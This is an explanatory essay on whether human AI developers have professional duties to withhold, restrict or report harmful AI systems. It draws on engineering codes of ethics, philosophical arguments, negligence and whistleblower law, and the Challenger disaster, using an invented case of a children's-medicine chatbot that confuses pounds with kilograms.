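# Professional duties of AI developers and engineers to withhold, restrict or report harmful systems

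## Professional codes in engineering and computing, and whom they bind

A professional code is the written standards of conduct that an engineering or computing society publishes for its members. Most codes centre on the public-welfare duty, the duty to put public safety, health and welfare before the interests of an employer or client. This duty bears on developers, meaning the people who design, train, test or ship AI systems, when they find or suspect that a system is harmful and their employer wants to release it (make it available outside the company) or keep it on sale.

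In an invented case, a company is a week away from launching a chatbot that advises parents on medicines for children. A tester notices that when a parent types a child's weight in pounds, the system sometimes treats the number as kilograms and recommends more than twice the right dose.

The company can withhold the system by not releasing it, or by delaying the release until the system meets some condition, such as a corrected dosing function. It can restrict the system by limiting who may use it, for what, or with which functions. For example, it might release the chatbot with dosing advice switched off, or only to pharmacists. If the fault comes to light after the launch, the company can withdraw the system or the faulty version from use. Whoever controls the launch makes these decisions, and that is probably not the tester. But she can report the danger on her own. Telling managers, a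 safety team or the board is internal reporting. Telling a regulator, the press or another outsider is external reporting, which most people know as whistleblowing. She can also refuse to approve the system, if the company asks for her approval.

### Who writes the codes, and what sanction stands behind them

The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) in the United States developed its code over several decades. According to its history of the code (NSPE, 2026), a magazine published a first suggested version in 1935, the society's board approved a short set of canons in 1946, and a formal code replaced the canons and later rules in 1964. Since 1954 a Board of Ethical Review has used hypothetical cases to show how the principles apply. Other societies do less to explain their codes. Schwartz (2017), NSPE's general counsel, surveyed such codes in *Engineering Society Codes of Ethics*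 and found that some are general guidance and others carry penalties.

Among developers, licensed professional engineers in the United States have the most to lose from a penalty. State law gives them special duties when they sign and seal plans, and an engineer who seals work outside her competence can lose her licence, as Schwartz explains, and with it the right to practise. The public-welfare duty also appears in the model rules for licensees in NCEES's *Summary of US Engineering Societies’ Codes of Ethics*, a comparison by the national council of licensing examiners. Licensees must notify their employer and any other appropriate authority when someone overrules their judgement and the public is in danger, and they must report other people's breaches of the rules to the licensing board. Such rules have legal force in states that adopt them.

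An unlicensed member of a professional society can lose only their membership. Under the bylaws of IEEE (2022), the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a hearing board makes findings on a complaint, and two-thirds of the directors present must vote to sustain them. The directors may reduce the hearing board's recommended penalty but not increase it, and the heaviest penalty is expulsion. AAAI, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, also lists suspension and expulsion as penalties. The enforcement procedures of ACM, the Association for Computing Machinery, list more sanctions, starting with a letter of admonishment and including bans from conferences and from publishing in ACM's journals. After a hearing before ACM's full Council, a sanction takes effect only if three-fourths of all Council members agree.

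Expulsion from a professional society may damage a member's reputation, particularly for a researcher who needs the society's conferences, but no employer has to act on it. Few cases lead to expulsion. ACM receives five to ten complaints a year under its code, and two to five of them fall within its scope and have enough evidence to investigate, according to an article on enforcement in Communications of the ACM, the society's magazine. ACM had nearly 100,000 members when it revised the code in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Capturing the conscience of the computing profession*. The complaints cover breaches of every kind, so fewer still must concern dangerous systems. ACM may also decline a complaint if it is the subject of legal action or a government investigation, or if another organisation has a more substantial interest in the dispute. A dispute over whether a company should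 have released an AI system could easily meet one of these conditions.

IEEE can support its members as well as discipline them. A member whose livelihood is at risk because she followed the code may ask for help. The ethics committee investigates, and the directors then have full discretion over whether to publish findings in her favour or take part in a court case as a friend of the court, where they may address only points of ethical principle.

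Most AI developers need neither a licence nor a professional membership to train or ship a model, despite proposals going back decades to license software work. Some codes nonetheless address them. The IEEE Computer Society's *Code of Ethics*, which a joint task force with ACM wrote for software engineers, sets out obligations for anyone "claiming to be or aspiring to be a software engineer". The task force behind ACM's 2018 code wrote in Communications of the ACM that its principles are for all computing professionals, while its compliance procedures cover only members and ACM's own events. The code therefore carries no sanction for a developer who never joined, and any obligation she has to follow it must come from moral reasons that would apply without it.

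Companies are not members of professional societies, but a closing note to the NSPE code says that the code applies to individuals whatever form their business takes, because real people perform professional services and make and carry out business policies. On that view, an engineer who becomes a vice-president still has a duty to protect public welfare when helping to set a launch date. But if no one involved in that decision is a member of a professional society, no society can discipline them.

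### What the clauses require

The five codes most relevant to AI work are the NSPE code, the IEEE code, the joint software engineering code, ACM's general code (2018), and AAAI's adaptation of the ACM code for AI professionals.

| Code and date of text | On approving or releasing | On reporting a danger |
|---|---|---|
| NSPE, 2019 | Approve only documents that conform to applicable standards (II.1.b). If the client insists on substandard plans, notify the authorities and withdraw from the project (III.2.b). | When overruled and life or property is in danger, notify the employer or client "and such other authority as may be appropriate" (II.1.a). |
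| IEEE, 2020 | No clause. | "disclose promptly factors that might endanger the public or the environment" |
| IEEE Computer Society and ACM, software engineering, 1999 | Approve software only with "a well-founded belief that it is safe", meets specifications and passes appropriate tests (1.03). | Disclose any actual or potential danger, on reasonable belief, to "appropriate persons or authorities" (1.04). |
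| ACM, 2018 | Keep reassessing a system with unpredictable risks, "or it should not be deployed" (2.5). | Report any signs of risk. If leaders do not act, it "may be necessary" to blow the whistle (1.2). |
| AAAI, 2019 | As ACM (2.5). | As ACM (1.2). |

The codes would guide the tester differently if she told her manager about the dosing error and the manager decided to launch anyway. Under the NSPE code, she must then notify her employer and any other appropriate authority, because the manager has overruled her judgement and lives are in danger. IEEE members have a broader duty to disclose dangers promptly, but their code doesn't specify whom to tell or in what order. The ACM code puts reporting to the company's leaders first and external reporting second. It also cautions that capricious or misguided reports can themselves do harm, so a professional should assess the situation carefully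 before making one. An earlier draft, which the task force published in Communications of the ACM, limited the duty to risks of "serious personal or social harm". The adopted text dropped that qualifier and covers any sign of a risk that might cause harm.

None of the five names the authority. Schwartz concedes that the phrase "appropriate authorities" is vague and gives engineers little guidance on which agency to approach. The tester might reasonably think of a medicines regulator. A developer worried about a general-purpose model would have a harder time choosing, because the model has many uses and no single regulator covers them all.

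Clauses 1.03 and 1.04 of the IEEE Computer Society text set different burdens of proof. Under clause 1.03, an engineer may approve software only if she has good grounds to think it safe, so not knowing is reason enough to refuse. Under clause 1.04, disclosure depends on a reasonable belief that there is a danger, meaning one that a competent person with the same evidence could hold, even if it proves wrong. A tester who ran too few trials to show anything either way should refuse approval but would not yet have a danger to disclose. Clause 1.03 is hard to apply to language models because they give wrong answers at some rate on almost any long test, and the clause leaves the engineer to decide what rate is compatible with "safe".

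It also assumes that someone's approval is required. A building project may be unable to proceed without an engineer's seal, so the engineer's refusal can stop it. No company needs such a seal to release a chatbot. If the tester declines to approve the launch, her manager can usually get approval from someone else or launch without it.

The closest thing to a rule on withholding is in ACM's principle 2.5, which allows a company to deploy a system whose future risks nobody can reliably predict, provided it keeps reassessing the system in use. Principle 2.9, on security, adds that where misuse or harm is predictable or unavoidable, "the best option may be to not implement the system". The codes offer less guidance on withdrawal. Under principle 3.6, leaders retiring a system that users still depend on should look for alternatives and give warning long before support ends. That advice suits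 an accounting package better than a chatbot that is giving children double doses. Principle 1.2 fits such an emergency better, because it requires those responsible for unintended harm to undo or mitigate it as far as possible. Under principle 3.7, leaders should also monitor how far a system has become part of society's infrastructure, and expect their responsibilities to change as it does.

Duties of confidentiality can conflict with duties to report. The NSPE code forbids engineers to reveal information without the client's or employer's consent, except where the law or the code itself authorises or requires it (II.1.c). A duty to notify an authority presumably counts as such an exception, but a later clause (III.4) repeats the ban for confidential business and technical information without stating any exception. ACM's principle 1.7 lifts confidentiality for evidence that someone has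 broken the law, the organisation's rules or the code, but only for disclosure to appropriate authorities. Neither code clearly permits disclosure to a journalist.

The IEEE Computer Society text also binds managers, who must not ask an engineer to do anything inconsistent with the code (5.11) or punish anyone for expressing ethical concerns about a project (5.12). IEEE members undertake not to retaliate, whether by dismissal, demotion or other punishment, against people who report a violation of the IEEE code.

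The verbs also differ in force, with NSPE's code using "shall" and ACM's mostly using "should". ACM's task force chose the softer approach deliberately, explaining in Communications of the ACM that it had replaced the "moral imperatives" of the 1992 code with "ethical principles" because it wanted to guide a broad community rather than hand down rigid rules. It also turned down requests for clauses on artificial intelligence because, it argued, the right conduct follows from the general principles and supporting materials are easier to update than a code. The adopted text still includes a call for "extraordinary care" with machine learning systems. AAAI's code is for AI professionals, but its clauses on harm, risk and retirement are ACM's with "AI professional" in place of "computing professional". It has no clause on publishing a model's weights or on internal use (running a system inside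 the company before or without release).

None of the five texts shows a revision from 2025 or 2026. The latest amendment listed in NSPE's history of its code dates from 2019 and concerns dignity and discrimination. Idaho State University reproduces the IEEE code with revisions through June 2020, and the IEEE Computer Society was still posting the 1999 software engineering code in 2026. Civil engineers have done more to address new technology. Britain's Institution of Civil Engineers overhauled its code in April 2026, partly in response to the rise of AI (ICE, 2026). The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE) asks members to consider the limitations and implications of emerging technologies in their work.

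### Code, law and company policy

The tester's obligations come from the law and company policy as well as from a professional code. Legislatures and regulators make the law, and courts and agencies enforce it. Much of it binds the company, which may, for instance, have to send an authority an incident report, or notice of a harmful event. Company policy might include a release checklist or a rule about who may speak to journalists. Management writes that policy, enforces it through the employment relationship, and can usually amend or waive it, even shortly before a launch.

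ACM's principle 2.3 uses "rules" to mean both laws and company policies. Professionals must follow these rules unless there is a compelling ethical justification to do otherwise. They should consider challenging a bad rule through existing channels before breaking it, and must accept responsibility if they do break it. The IEEE Computer Society code allows disobeying the law in exceptional circumstances, where compliance would be inconsistent with the public interest (6.06). NSPE and IEEE make no such allowance, and their members undertake to act lawfully. The difference is moral rather than legal, since permission from a professional society is not a defence in court.

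The law also limits what a professional society may write into its code. NSPE's code once banned competitive bidding, which the society defended by arguing that engineers who compete on price might compromise safety. According to NSPE, the US Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978, and the society deleted the ban. A society that told its members to refuse all work on some class of AI product might also be accused of restraining trade.

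Company policy, the law and the professional code can require different things of the tester. If the company's release checklist asks only for a manager's sign-off, she has satisfied company policy once the manager signs, and the law may require nothing further of her personally. The code may still oblige her to notify an authority, even where company policy forbids staff to contact outsiders. Schwartz argues that an employer's confidentiality terms cannot bar disclosure when the public is in danger. The codes support this view well as a reading of professional ethics, but employment law determines whether the company may dismiss her for acting on it.

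## Why developers may owe the public a duty that outranks the employer

Professional societies state the public-welfare duty in their codes but give little argument for it there, so people who never joined one have little reason to think it applies to them. Suppose a machine-learning researcher with no licence or memberships trained the model behind the children's medicine chatbot, and the tester has just told him about the dosing error. He might accept that IEEE members have undertaken to put the public first and still ask why he has the same duty.

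### Where the duty could come from

One argument is that a profession owes the public this duty as its side of a bargain with society. Cleveland State University's *Ethics & Professional Responsibility*, a textbook chapter for engineering students, makes this argument by comparing engineers with doctors and lawyers. Their work takes uncommon expertise and affects something people cannot do without. Most people can't tell whether a bridge will hold, for example, so they have to trust the engineers who design and inspect it. Society lets such experts largely govern themselves, through associations that set standards for admission and conduct. In return, the experts commit to using their knowledge for the public good and to holding one another to account. On this view, an engineer who accepts this freedom and then puts the company's finances ahead of public safety has broken the bargain.

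The part about expertise fits the researcher well, since parents cannot inspect how he trained the model. But he never received the self-government that the public is supposed to grant in exchange. No association of machine-learning researchers controls who may train a model the way a bar association controls who may practise law. A defender of the argument could reply that governments let AI companies set many of their own safety standards, which is also a kind of self-government. But the company has that freedom, so any duty owed to the public in return would fall on the company rather than on him.

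A code can also be an agreement among the practitioners themselves, with society left out of it. The philosopher Michael Davis (2009), in *Thinking Like an Engineer*, makes a code of ethics central both to advising engineers and to judging their conduct. He sees the code as a convention that engineers keep because each of them gains when the others keep it. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. Most engineers would rather not do dangerous work, but one who refuses alone may simply lose the job to someone less careful.
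2. If nearly all engineers keep the same standard, an employer who replaces one of them will struggle to find another who will do what she refused to do.
3. Each engineer therefore gains from the others' compliance. Refusing costs her less, and she shares in the public trust that makes engineering a well-paid occupation.
4. Anyone who takes these gains by calling herself an engineer should, in fairness, keep the standard too.

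A professional code of ethics has to outrank the employer's instructions because a standard that gave way whenever a manager objected would not protect engineers from pressure.

Engineers can be bound by their profession's code without signing anything. Davis points out in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Engineering and ethics* (1998) that only licensed engineers formally commit to a code when they enter the profession. Other engineers who break the code still cannot plead that they never promised to follow it, because the profession holds that they committed themselves when they claimed to be engineers. Many people who train models have "engineer" in their job titles, and on this view the title commits them to the code. A researcher who calls himself a scientist could say that he made no such claim.

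His better reply is that the second step is false in his field. The manager can usually find somebody else to approve the launch, so any convention among AI developers does little to protect him. Fairness doesn't require him to keep a convention if he gains nothing from it. Davis's argument would then give him a reason to help start a convention, which is weaker than a duty to keep one. Byrne (2000), in a review of *Thinking Like an Engineer*, summarises Davis's idea of a profession as an organised group of practitioners who limit their activities through a code. Most AI developers have not organised themselves in that way. The parents are also not parties to the convention, so if engineers agreed to drop the safety clause, the parents' complaint would have to come from ordinary morality.

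The remaining argument rests on ordinary morality and doesn't depend on belonging to a profession. Everyone has a duty to take care not to expose others to serious harm. How much care a person owes depends on how much harm she could do and how well placed she is to foresee it. The philosopher John Ladd held that who bears a moral responsibility depends largely on differences in power, which usually consists of "superior knowledge and ability to affect outcomes". Developers know about a system's faults before anyone outside the company does and can often correct them, so they owe the public more care than a passer-by would. An employment contract cannot cancel this duty, because the public never agreed to the contract and developers cannot release themselves from a duty to the public by making a promise to an employer.

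Davis (2010), in *Ain't No One Here But Us Social Forces*, doubts that power alone creates responsibilities of this kind. He retells a joke about an engineer sent to the guillotine in revolutionary Paris. The guillotine has just jammed twice, sparing a priest and a lawyer, and the engineer looks up from under the blade and says he can see the problem. Davis argues that the engineer took on responsibility for the machine by speaking up, and would have had none if he had kept quiet. But Davis also accepts that a bystander who could easily save a drowning child is to blame if she does nothing, although she did not cause the death. An AI researcher who helped build a harmful system has less of an excuse than either the engineer or the bystander.

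Of the three arguments, this one applies to him most securely, but it is also the least precise. It doesn't specify which authority he should notify, and it allows him to consider what he would sacrifice, which is little for the drowning child's rescuer but might be his job in his case. What it requires also depends on what a person knows and can do. A contractor who labelled a few thousand images without knowing their purpose has a far weaker duty than the researcher. For developers outside the societies, the codes are probably best read as careful guidance on a duty they already have.

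### What loyalty to the employer covers

Many codes also require engineers to act as a "faithful agent or trustee" of their employer or client. Schwartz takes the phrase to mean that an engineer should be open and direct with the employer and act for its benefit, within the limits of public safety. He rejects reading it as blind obedience. A faithful agent passes on unwelcome news, such as that a project will not meet the client's needs, that it will cost more than the estimate, or that a contractor is committing fraud. The tester is being loyal in this way when she tells her manager about the dosing error.

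Loyalty also includes confidentiality, which covers trade secrets, technical processes and sensitive business information. In an AI company, this would presumably protect the model's weights, training methods and plans for unreleased products. The tester can keep nearly all of this information confidential and still report the danger. A regulator needs to know which questions produce a double dose, and the tester can explain that without handing over the model.

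Engineers differ here from lawyers and doctors, who, as Schwartz notes, owe their main duty to the client or patient. A likely reason is that a bad treatment would hurt the patient, who can refuse it, while an engineer's mistakes often don't hurt the client. If the chatbot fails, the company may lose money, but children get the wrong dose, and their parents had no say in the launch. The company also has managers and lawyers to protect its interests, while the parents can rely only on someone inside the company who knows about the fault and is willing to speak.

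The ranking matters only when the two duties conflict, and a manager can create that conflict by asking an engineer to set aside engineering judgement. In January 1986 engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's boosters, unanimously advised against launching Challenger in near-freezing weather. The seals between the booster segments lost resilience in the cold, and the company had done almost no tests below 40°F. The space centre would not launch without the company's approval. Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, held out until his boss told him to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund then approved the launch, and seven astronauts died. Cleveland State University's textbook treats his change of mind as a failure to serve the public good. It was arguably also disloyal to Morton Thiokol, which employed him for the engineering judgement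 he withheld that night.

### Whether AI development is a profession

A developer could object that these arguments are about professions and that AI development isn't one. The objection is fair by the textbook's own criteria, which are that a profession has advanced expertise, regulates itself and serves some important public good. AI developers have the expertise but do not regulate themselves as professions do. It is also hard to name a public good that they all serve, as doctors serve health, when the same model may both write advertisements and advise on medicines.

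The objection defeats the bargain argument, at least for individual developers, and weakens Davis's argument, but it barely affects the argument from knowledge and power. According to Davis's encyclopedia entry, English engineers had no formal code of ethics until at least the mid-1800s, American engineers until at least 1900, and German engineers until at least the 1950s. An English engineer in 1820 who knew that his bridge would collapse would still have done wrong to let people cross it, even though he had no code to consult.

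Professional status affects how easily others can judge a developer's conduct. Structural engineers share standards for how much load a bridge must bear, but AI developers agree much less on how many wrong answers a medical chatbot may give. A developer who acts in good faith may therefore struggle to show that she did enough. That is a reason to develop shared standards, and proposals to license AI developers are partly meant to create them.

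### The problem of many hands

Hundreds of people may contribute to one AI system, and each can say that the harm was not her doing. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, and in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for the result. Thompson's *Designing Responsibility* (2017) applies the same idea to companies, including banks and oil firms. In the chatbot's case, one developer wrote the code that reads a child's weight, another chose the test questions, the researcher trained the model and a manager set the launch date, all without meaning to hurt anyone.

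Thompson thinks that ordinary ideas of responsibility still apply in large organisations if people stop accepting bad excuses. On the usual view, someone is responsible for an outcome if her act or omission was one of its causes and she did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Many people deny that they caused an outcome by saying that someone else would have done the same thing. Thompson answers that if this excuse works for one person, it works for every possible replacement, so nobody is responsible. He therefore counts an act as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it, setting aside any other act that would have been enough to produce it. A researcher who approves the launch of a harmful system is thus a cause of the harm, even if a colleague would otherwise have approved it.

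Davis also rejects this excuse, partly because he thinks it is usually untrue. He argues that engineers have adopted common standards, so an employer will rarely find a replacement who is both able and willing to break them. That may be true of a bridge that needs a licensed engineer's seal, but it is much less plausible for a chatbot launch. Thompson's reply is stronger there because it applies even when someone else would do the work.

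Ignorance is a better excuse, but only when it is neither deliberate nor negligent. In Thompson's view, an executive can be responsible for a mistake even if she did not foresee that exact mistake, provided she should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely. For instance, pressure to finish a job quickly makes people more likely to compromise on safety. Confusing pounds with kilograms is a foreseeable kind of mistake in a system that gives doses by weight. On compulsion, Davis distinguishes having no choice from having no attractive choice. An employee whose manager threatens to dismiss her still has a choice, though not an attractive one.

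Describing the outcome narrowly also helps. Two or three people at the company are probably responsible for launching a dosing function that no one had tested in pounds, even if nobody seems responsible for "harm from medical chatbots". Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees distinguish a responsibility void, in which several people's actions combine to produce an outcome for which none of them is responsible, from fragmented responsibility, in which they are responsible for different features of the outcome. The chatbot looks like a case of fragmentation. *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (Braham and van Hees 2009) argues that theorists have been too quick to conclude that joint action leaves gaps in individual responsibility.

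Part of the duty applies before anyone knows who was at fault. Davis's example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that killed three patients and seriously burned three more. Investigators took months to trace the malfunction to several faults, including at least two software errors and a faulty microswitch. Poor testing and the lack of hardware interlocks made these faults worse, and hospitals were negligent in at least two cases. Davis argues that the manufacturer's engineers owed the public an investigation as soon as the machine seemed a possible cause. He adds that responsibility does not always shrink when people share it. If six defendants split a compensation bill, each still has to explain her own part in full.

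AI complicates this duty because developers often cannot predict what their systems will do. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) discusses the "responsibility gap", a term Andreas Matthias introduced in 2004. If a manufacturer can neither foresee nor control how a machine will behave, it is hard to hold the manufacturer responsible for the result. For crimes that AI agents commit, Krook would close part of the gap by making developers strictly liable, without proof of fault, for some public harms. The gap exists when developers could not have foreseen the harm. It does not excuse a researcher once a tester has shown him an error, and the public-welfare duty applies mainly to people who have already found or suspected a danger.

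Thompson admits that his approach has a limit, because after an oil spill or a banking crisis, the faults of all the individuals together can still look small beside the damage. He therefore wants organisations to make named people responsible for finding and correcting flaws in how the organisation works, so that everyone knows whom to blame if they fail. These overseers need to know the organisation well and be independent of the people they oversee, which is difficult because inside knowledge tends to come from friendships with colleagues. In an AI company, such a person might decide which tests a medical product must pass before release, and she would be less independent if her bonus depended on the launch.

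### Whether engineers or elected governments should decide

How much risk the public should bear, and for what benefit, is partly a question of values. Voters elect governments, not researchers, to settle such questions. Researchers may also misjudge consequences outside their field. Davis quotes the writer Samuel Florman, who pointed out in 1978 that an engineer designing a rapid transit system cannot also become an expert in acoustics, urban planning and the habits of woodland birds. A few hundred well-paid people in AI companies could seriously damage democratic government if they blocked every lawful product they disliked.

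This objection is strong when everyone knows the facts but people disagree about values. A developer who thinks companion chatbots are bad for society can argue against them or refuse to work on them. If he secretly sabotages one, he imposes his view on people who want to use it.

The dosing error is different because legislators cannot weigh a danger they have never heard of, and the duty to report gives officials facts they would otherwise lack. Schwartz adds that engineers have generally met their obligation once they have reported to the appropriate authorities, even if the response is unsatisfactory. Read this way, the duty leaves the final decision to public officials. If no official has considered the risk, the manager decides for the public, and neither the manager nor the researcher was elected.

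A government's earlier decision therefore matters. If a regulator has seen the test results and approved the chatbot, a developer who still objects has a good case for declining to take part but a much weaker one for obstructing the launch. If the regulator approved it based on results that left out the error, the approval gives the developer very little reason to defer, and the developer should make sure the regulator gets the missing results.

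### How negligence law treats professional standards

Courts face a similar question about who should set the standard. In a negligence claim, the injured person must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, fell below a reasonable standard and so caused the harm. When the defendant is a doctor, English courts take much of that standard from the medical profession. Under the Bolam test, from a 1957 case, a doctor is not negligent in diagnosis or treatment if she followed a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper, even if other doctors disagree with it (Gatehouse Chambers, *Invitation to treat*, 2023).

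On its own, this test would let a profession protect its members by agreeing on a low standard. The House of Lords addressed that danger in the 1997 Bolitho case. According to the judgment, quoted in isurv's *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority*, a judge may find a doctor negligent despite supporting expert opinion if nobody can show that the opinion is "reasonable or responsible". The opinion must have a logical basis, which includes weighing the risks against the benefits. Lord Browne-Wilkinson expected that judges would very seldom have grounds to reject the genuine views of competent experts.

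Suppose a court applied the same approach to the chatbot. The company could call experienced developers to testify that other careful companies test medical chatbots the same way. But many parents weigh their children in pounds, and tests with weights in pounds take an afternoon. If all those companies skipped these tests, a judge could well find the practice illogical.

British courts have also largely stopped letting the medical profession decide what patients must be told. *Medical negligence and disclosure of alternative treatments* (2024) recounts that in *Montgomery* (2015) the UK Supreme Court ruled that the Bolam test, which judges doctors by accepted professional practice, no longer governs their duty to advise patients. Doctors must take reasonable care to tell patients about material risks and reasonable alternatives. In *McCulloch* (2023), according to the court's case summary,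 the family of a man who died of a cardiac arrest claimed that his cardiologist should have discussed anti-inflammatory drugs with him. The court used the Bolam test to decide which alternatives were reasonable, and the family lost. By analogy, a company might rely on other developers' opinions about how to test a chatbot, but not about whether to warn parents of an error it has already found.

That analogy is untested, because few cases on AI harm have reached the courts. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of legal experts led by the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a statement on how the law of England and Wales would apply to such cases. The statement does not bind courts, but lawyers expect it to influence them. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) concludes that the Bolam test still applies in clinical negligence when clinicians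 use AI. According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, the taskforce thinks companies that build or deploy AI are "highly likely" to be liable when a system acting autonomously causes harm, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. It thinks they are much less likely to be liable when others deliberately misuse a system, particularly a general-purpose one.

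Reasonable care will be harder to define for AI than for medicine. According to HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement*, the taskforce noted in its earlier draft that even a system's developers may not understand how it works, which makes it difficult to judge whether they programmed it carefully. Guidance from professional bodies could help. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) expects courts to draw on such guidance, and cites the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors, which has published rules for its members' use of AI. A judge might therefore use a professional code to decide what a careful developer would have done, even if the code cannot be used to discipline the researcher.

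The taskforce also has a partial answer to the problem of many hands. Normally a claimant must prove that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's breach. But when several parties' breaches contributed to a single harm, and no single contribution was necessary or sufficient to cause it, English law may accept proof that a party "materially contributed to the damage". Mishcon de Reya reports that the taskforce sees no reason in principle why courts could not use this approach for AI. A family might then win a claim against both the company that trained a model and the company that built a faulty product on it.

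The public-welfare duty still requires more of the researcher than negligence law does. Employers are generally liable for their employees' negligence at work, so a family would probably sue the company rather than him. The family would also have to show an injury. If he kept quiet about the error and by luck no child took a wrong dose, he would have failed in his duty to the parents, but they would have no claim against anyone.

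## How much evidence of harm is enough to act

In the invented case, the tester can reproduce the dosing error whenever she types a child's weight in pounds, so nobody at the company can reasonably doubt it. Most dangers are less clear when someone first notices them. Suppose she had only two complaints, from parents in a trial who thought the chatbot's dose looked high but had not kept the conversation. She would have to decide what to do before she knew whether anything was wrong.

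### Knowledge, reasonable belief and suspicion

A developer knows of a danger when she has seen the fault and can show it to other people. She has a reasonable belief when a competent person could draw the same conclusion from her evidence. She has a mere suspicion when the evidence fits a harmless explanation about as well as a dangerous one. For example, the two parents may have found a fault or misread a correct dose.

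California law similarly defines reasonable belief for employees who think their workplace is unsafe in an emergency. Under the text that CounselStack reproduces, the belief is reasonable if a reasonable person who knew what the employee knew at the time would see a real danger of death or serious injury, so what investigators discover later doesn't make the belief unreasonable.

A suspicion is enough reason to investigate and to tell a manager. Both take little effort, and the codes require little evidence for them. Under the IEEE Computer Society code, engineers must collect evidence and report promptly to the employer when, in their opinion, a project is likely to fail or "otherwise to be problematic" (2.06). A suspicion can also justify a short delay if a quick test would settle the matter. In this case, the test would be an afternoon of entering weights in different units.

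A reasonable belief supports stronger steps. The company should restrict the doubtful function or withhold the system until the doubt is resolved, and if managers refuse, the developer has grounds to report the problem externally. External reporting needs better evidence than internal reporting because a false alarm is harder to take back outside the company and may frighten parents away from a product that works. Once a developer knows of a serious danger, only its extent is left to investigate, and the company should withhold or withdraw the system until it has fixed the fault.

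The more serious the harm, the less evidence developers need before acting. A one-in-ten chance of fatal overdoses justifies a delay that the certainty of misspelt drug names does not.

### The tests in use

The IEEE Computer Society code requires engineers to have a "well-founded belief" that software is safe before they approve it. The two complaints are enough to mean that the tester lacks that belief, so she should refuse to approve the chatbot until she has checked them.

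ACM's rule for systems with unpredictable risks requires frequent reassessment in use, without setting a level of evidence for action. That suits a language model, whose makers cannot list its faults in advance. But the rule doesn't define "frequent" or specify what finding should end the release. A company could reassess a harmful chatbot every week, keep selling it, and claim to have followed principle 2.5, though it would breach the duty in principle 1.2 to mitigate harm.

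US whistleblower law demands the most evidence of harm. It protects federal employees who disclose what they reasonably believe is evidence of "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), the Federal Circuit applied those words by considering how likely, how soon and how serious the harm was. Teresa Chambers, the chief of the US Park Police, told a reporter in 2003 that her force was too small to protect the public, and the department dismissed her. The court held that the law protected her statement that accidents had increased on a parkway that often had two officers on patrol instead of the recommended four. She had identified a harm that had already happened and its cause. The law did not protect her disclosure that she had asked for $8 million more, because it revealed no specific danger.

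Harm need not already have occurred. In one of the earlier cases the court listed, a body armour designer won protection for reporting that real mines were far more powerful than the threat his employer had told him to design for. Many AI developers would find his complaint familiar, because it was about a gap between the conditions in the specification and those in use. But the law does not cover a danger that could cause harm only under "speculative or improbable conditions".

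The same wording is now used for other workplaces. The Department of Energy (2025) applies it to its contractors' employees, and the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill from May 2025, would apply it to dangers from AI. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, protects safety staff who report a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines by a high threshold of deaths or damage. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* warns that this test may deter people from reporting, because AI risks are novel and probabilistic and employees can rarely predict exactly what harm will follow.

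LawAI also found that the same statute sets two standards of belief. An employee needs only good faith to use the anonymous internal channel that large developers must provide, but she needs "reasonable cause to believe" in the danger to claim protection from retaliation. An employee with only an honest suspicion may therefore use the channel correctly and still have no claim under that section if the company identifies and punishes her.

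All these laws determine when an employee is safe from punishment, which is a separate question from when she ought to speak. With only two vague complaints, the tester should already refuse approval and tell her manager, but a court applying the federal test would probably find the danger too speculative to protect her. Her legal position is much stronger once she can name the input that produces a double dose.

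### Challenger and the burden of proof

When evidence is thin, the decision often depends on which side has to prove its case. The evening before the Challenger launch in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol had a launch forecast of about 26°F and no flight experience below 53°F. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident took testimony from people on both sides of that evening's teleconference.

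The engineers knew that on the 53°F flight a year earlier, hot gas had blown past the first of two rubber seals in a booster joint, leaving jet-black grease between the seals across a 110-degree arc. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, explained that cold hardens rubber, so sealing the joint would be like shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. He feared that the first seal would close too slowly and that the second might then not hold either.

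Some evidence weakened the case that cold made the seals unsafe. A flight at 75°F had also shown soot past a seal, though less than a colder flight had, and some participants concluded that temperature was not the cause. In tests, seals had still worked after engineers cut large pieces out of them. When someone asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. He had been trying since October to get data on the seals' resilience.

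The engineers, then, had a reasonable belief rather than knowledge. They recommended against launching below 53°F because they did not know what would happen at lower temperatures. George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said the recommendation appalled him but that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Robert Lund, the vice-president who later gave way, testified that Thiokol had always had to show NASA that it was ready to fly. That night, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", which the engineers could not do.

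Nobody could have proved that the joints would fail. Richard Feynman, the physicist on the Commission, pointed out that five of them held even on the fatal flight, so an engineer who had "proved" that they would all fail would have been wrong. A fault that occurs only sometimes can kill people even though nobody can prove beforehand that the system will fail. The chatbot presents the same difficulty, because most of its answers would be right.

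The engineers could have made a stronger case with the data they had. The argument that night focused on two flights that had come back with soot past the seals. The Presidential Commission later plotted seal damage against temperature, first for the damaged flights alone and then for all flights. Only the second plot can show whether damage is more common in the cold, because it includes the undamaged flights, and it makes the effect much easier to see. A developer who collects only the chatbot's bad answers makes the same mistake, because she must also count the good answers to tell whether pounds are the problem.

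There are good reasons to place the burden of proof on whoever wants to launch a system. The company controls the testing, so if it may launch whenever the evidence is unclear, it gains by not testing. It also takes most of the profit, while other people bear most of the injuries. Launching too early can also cause deaths, which are permanent, while a company that waits can usually still launch later.

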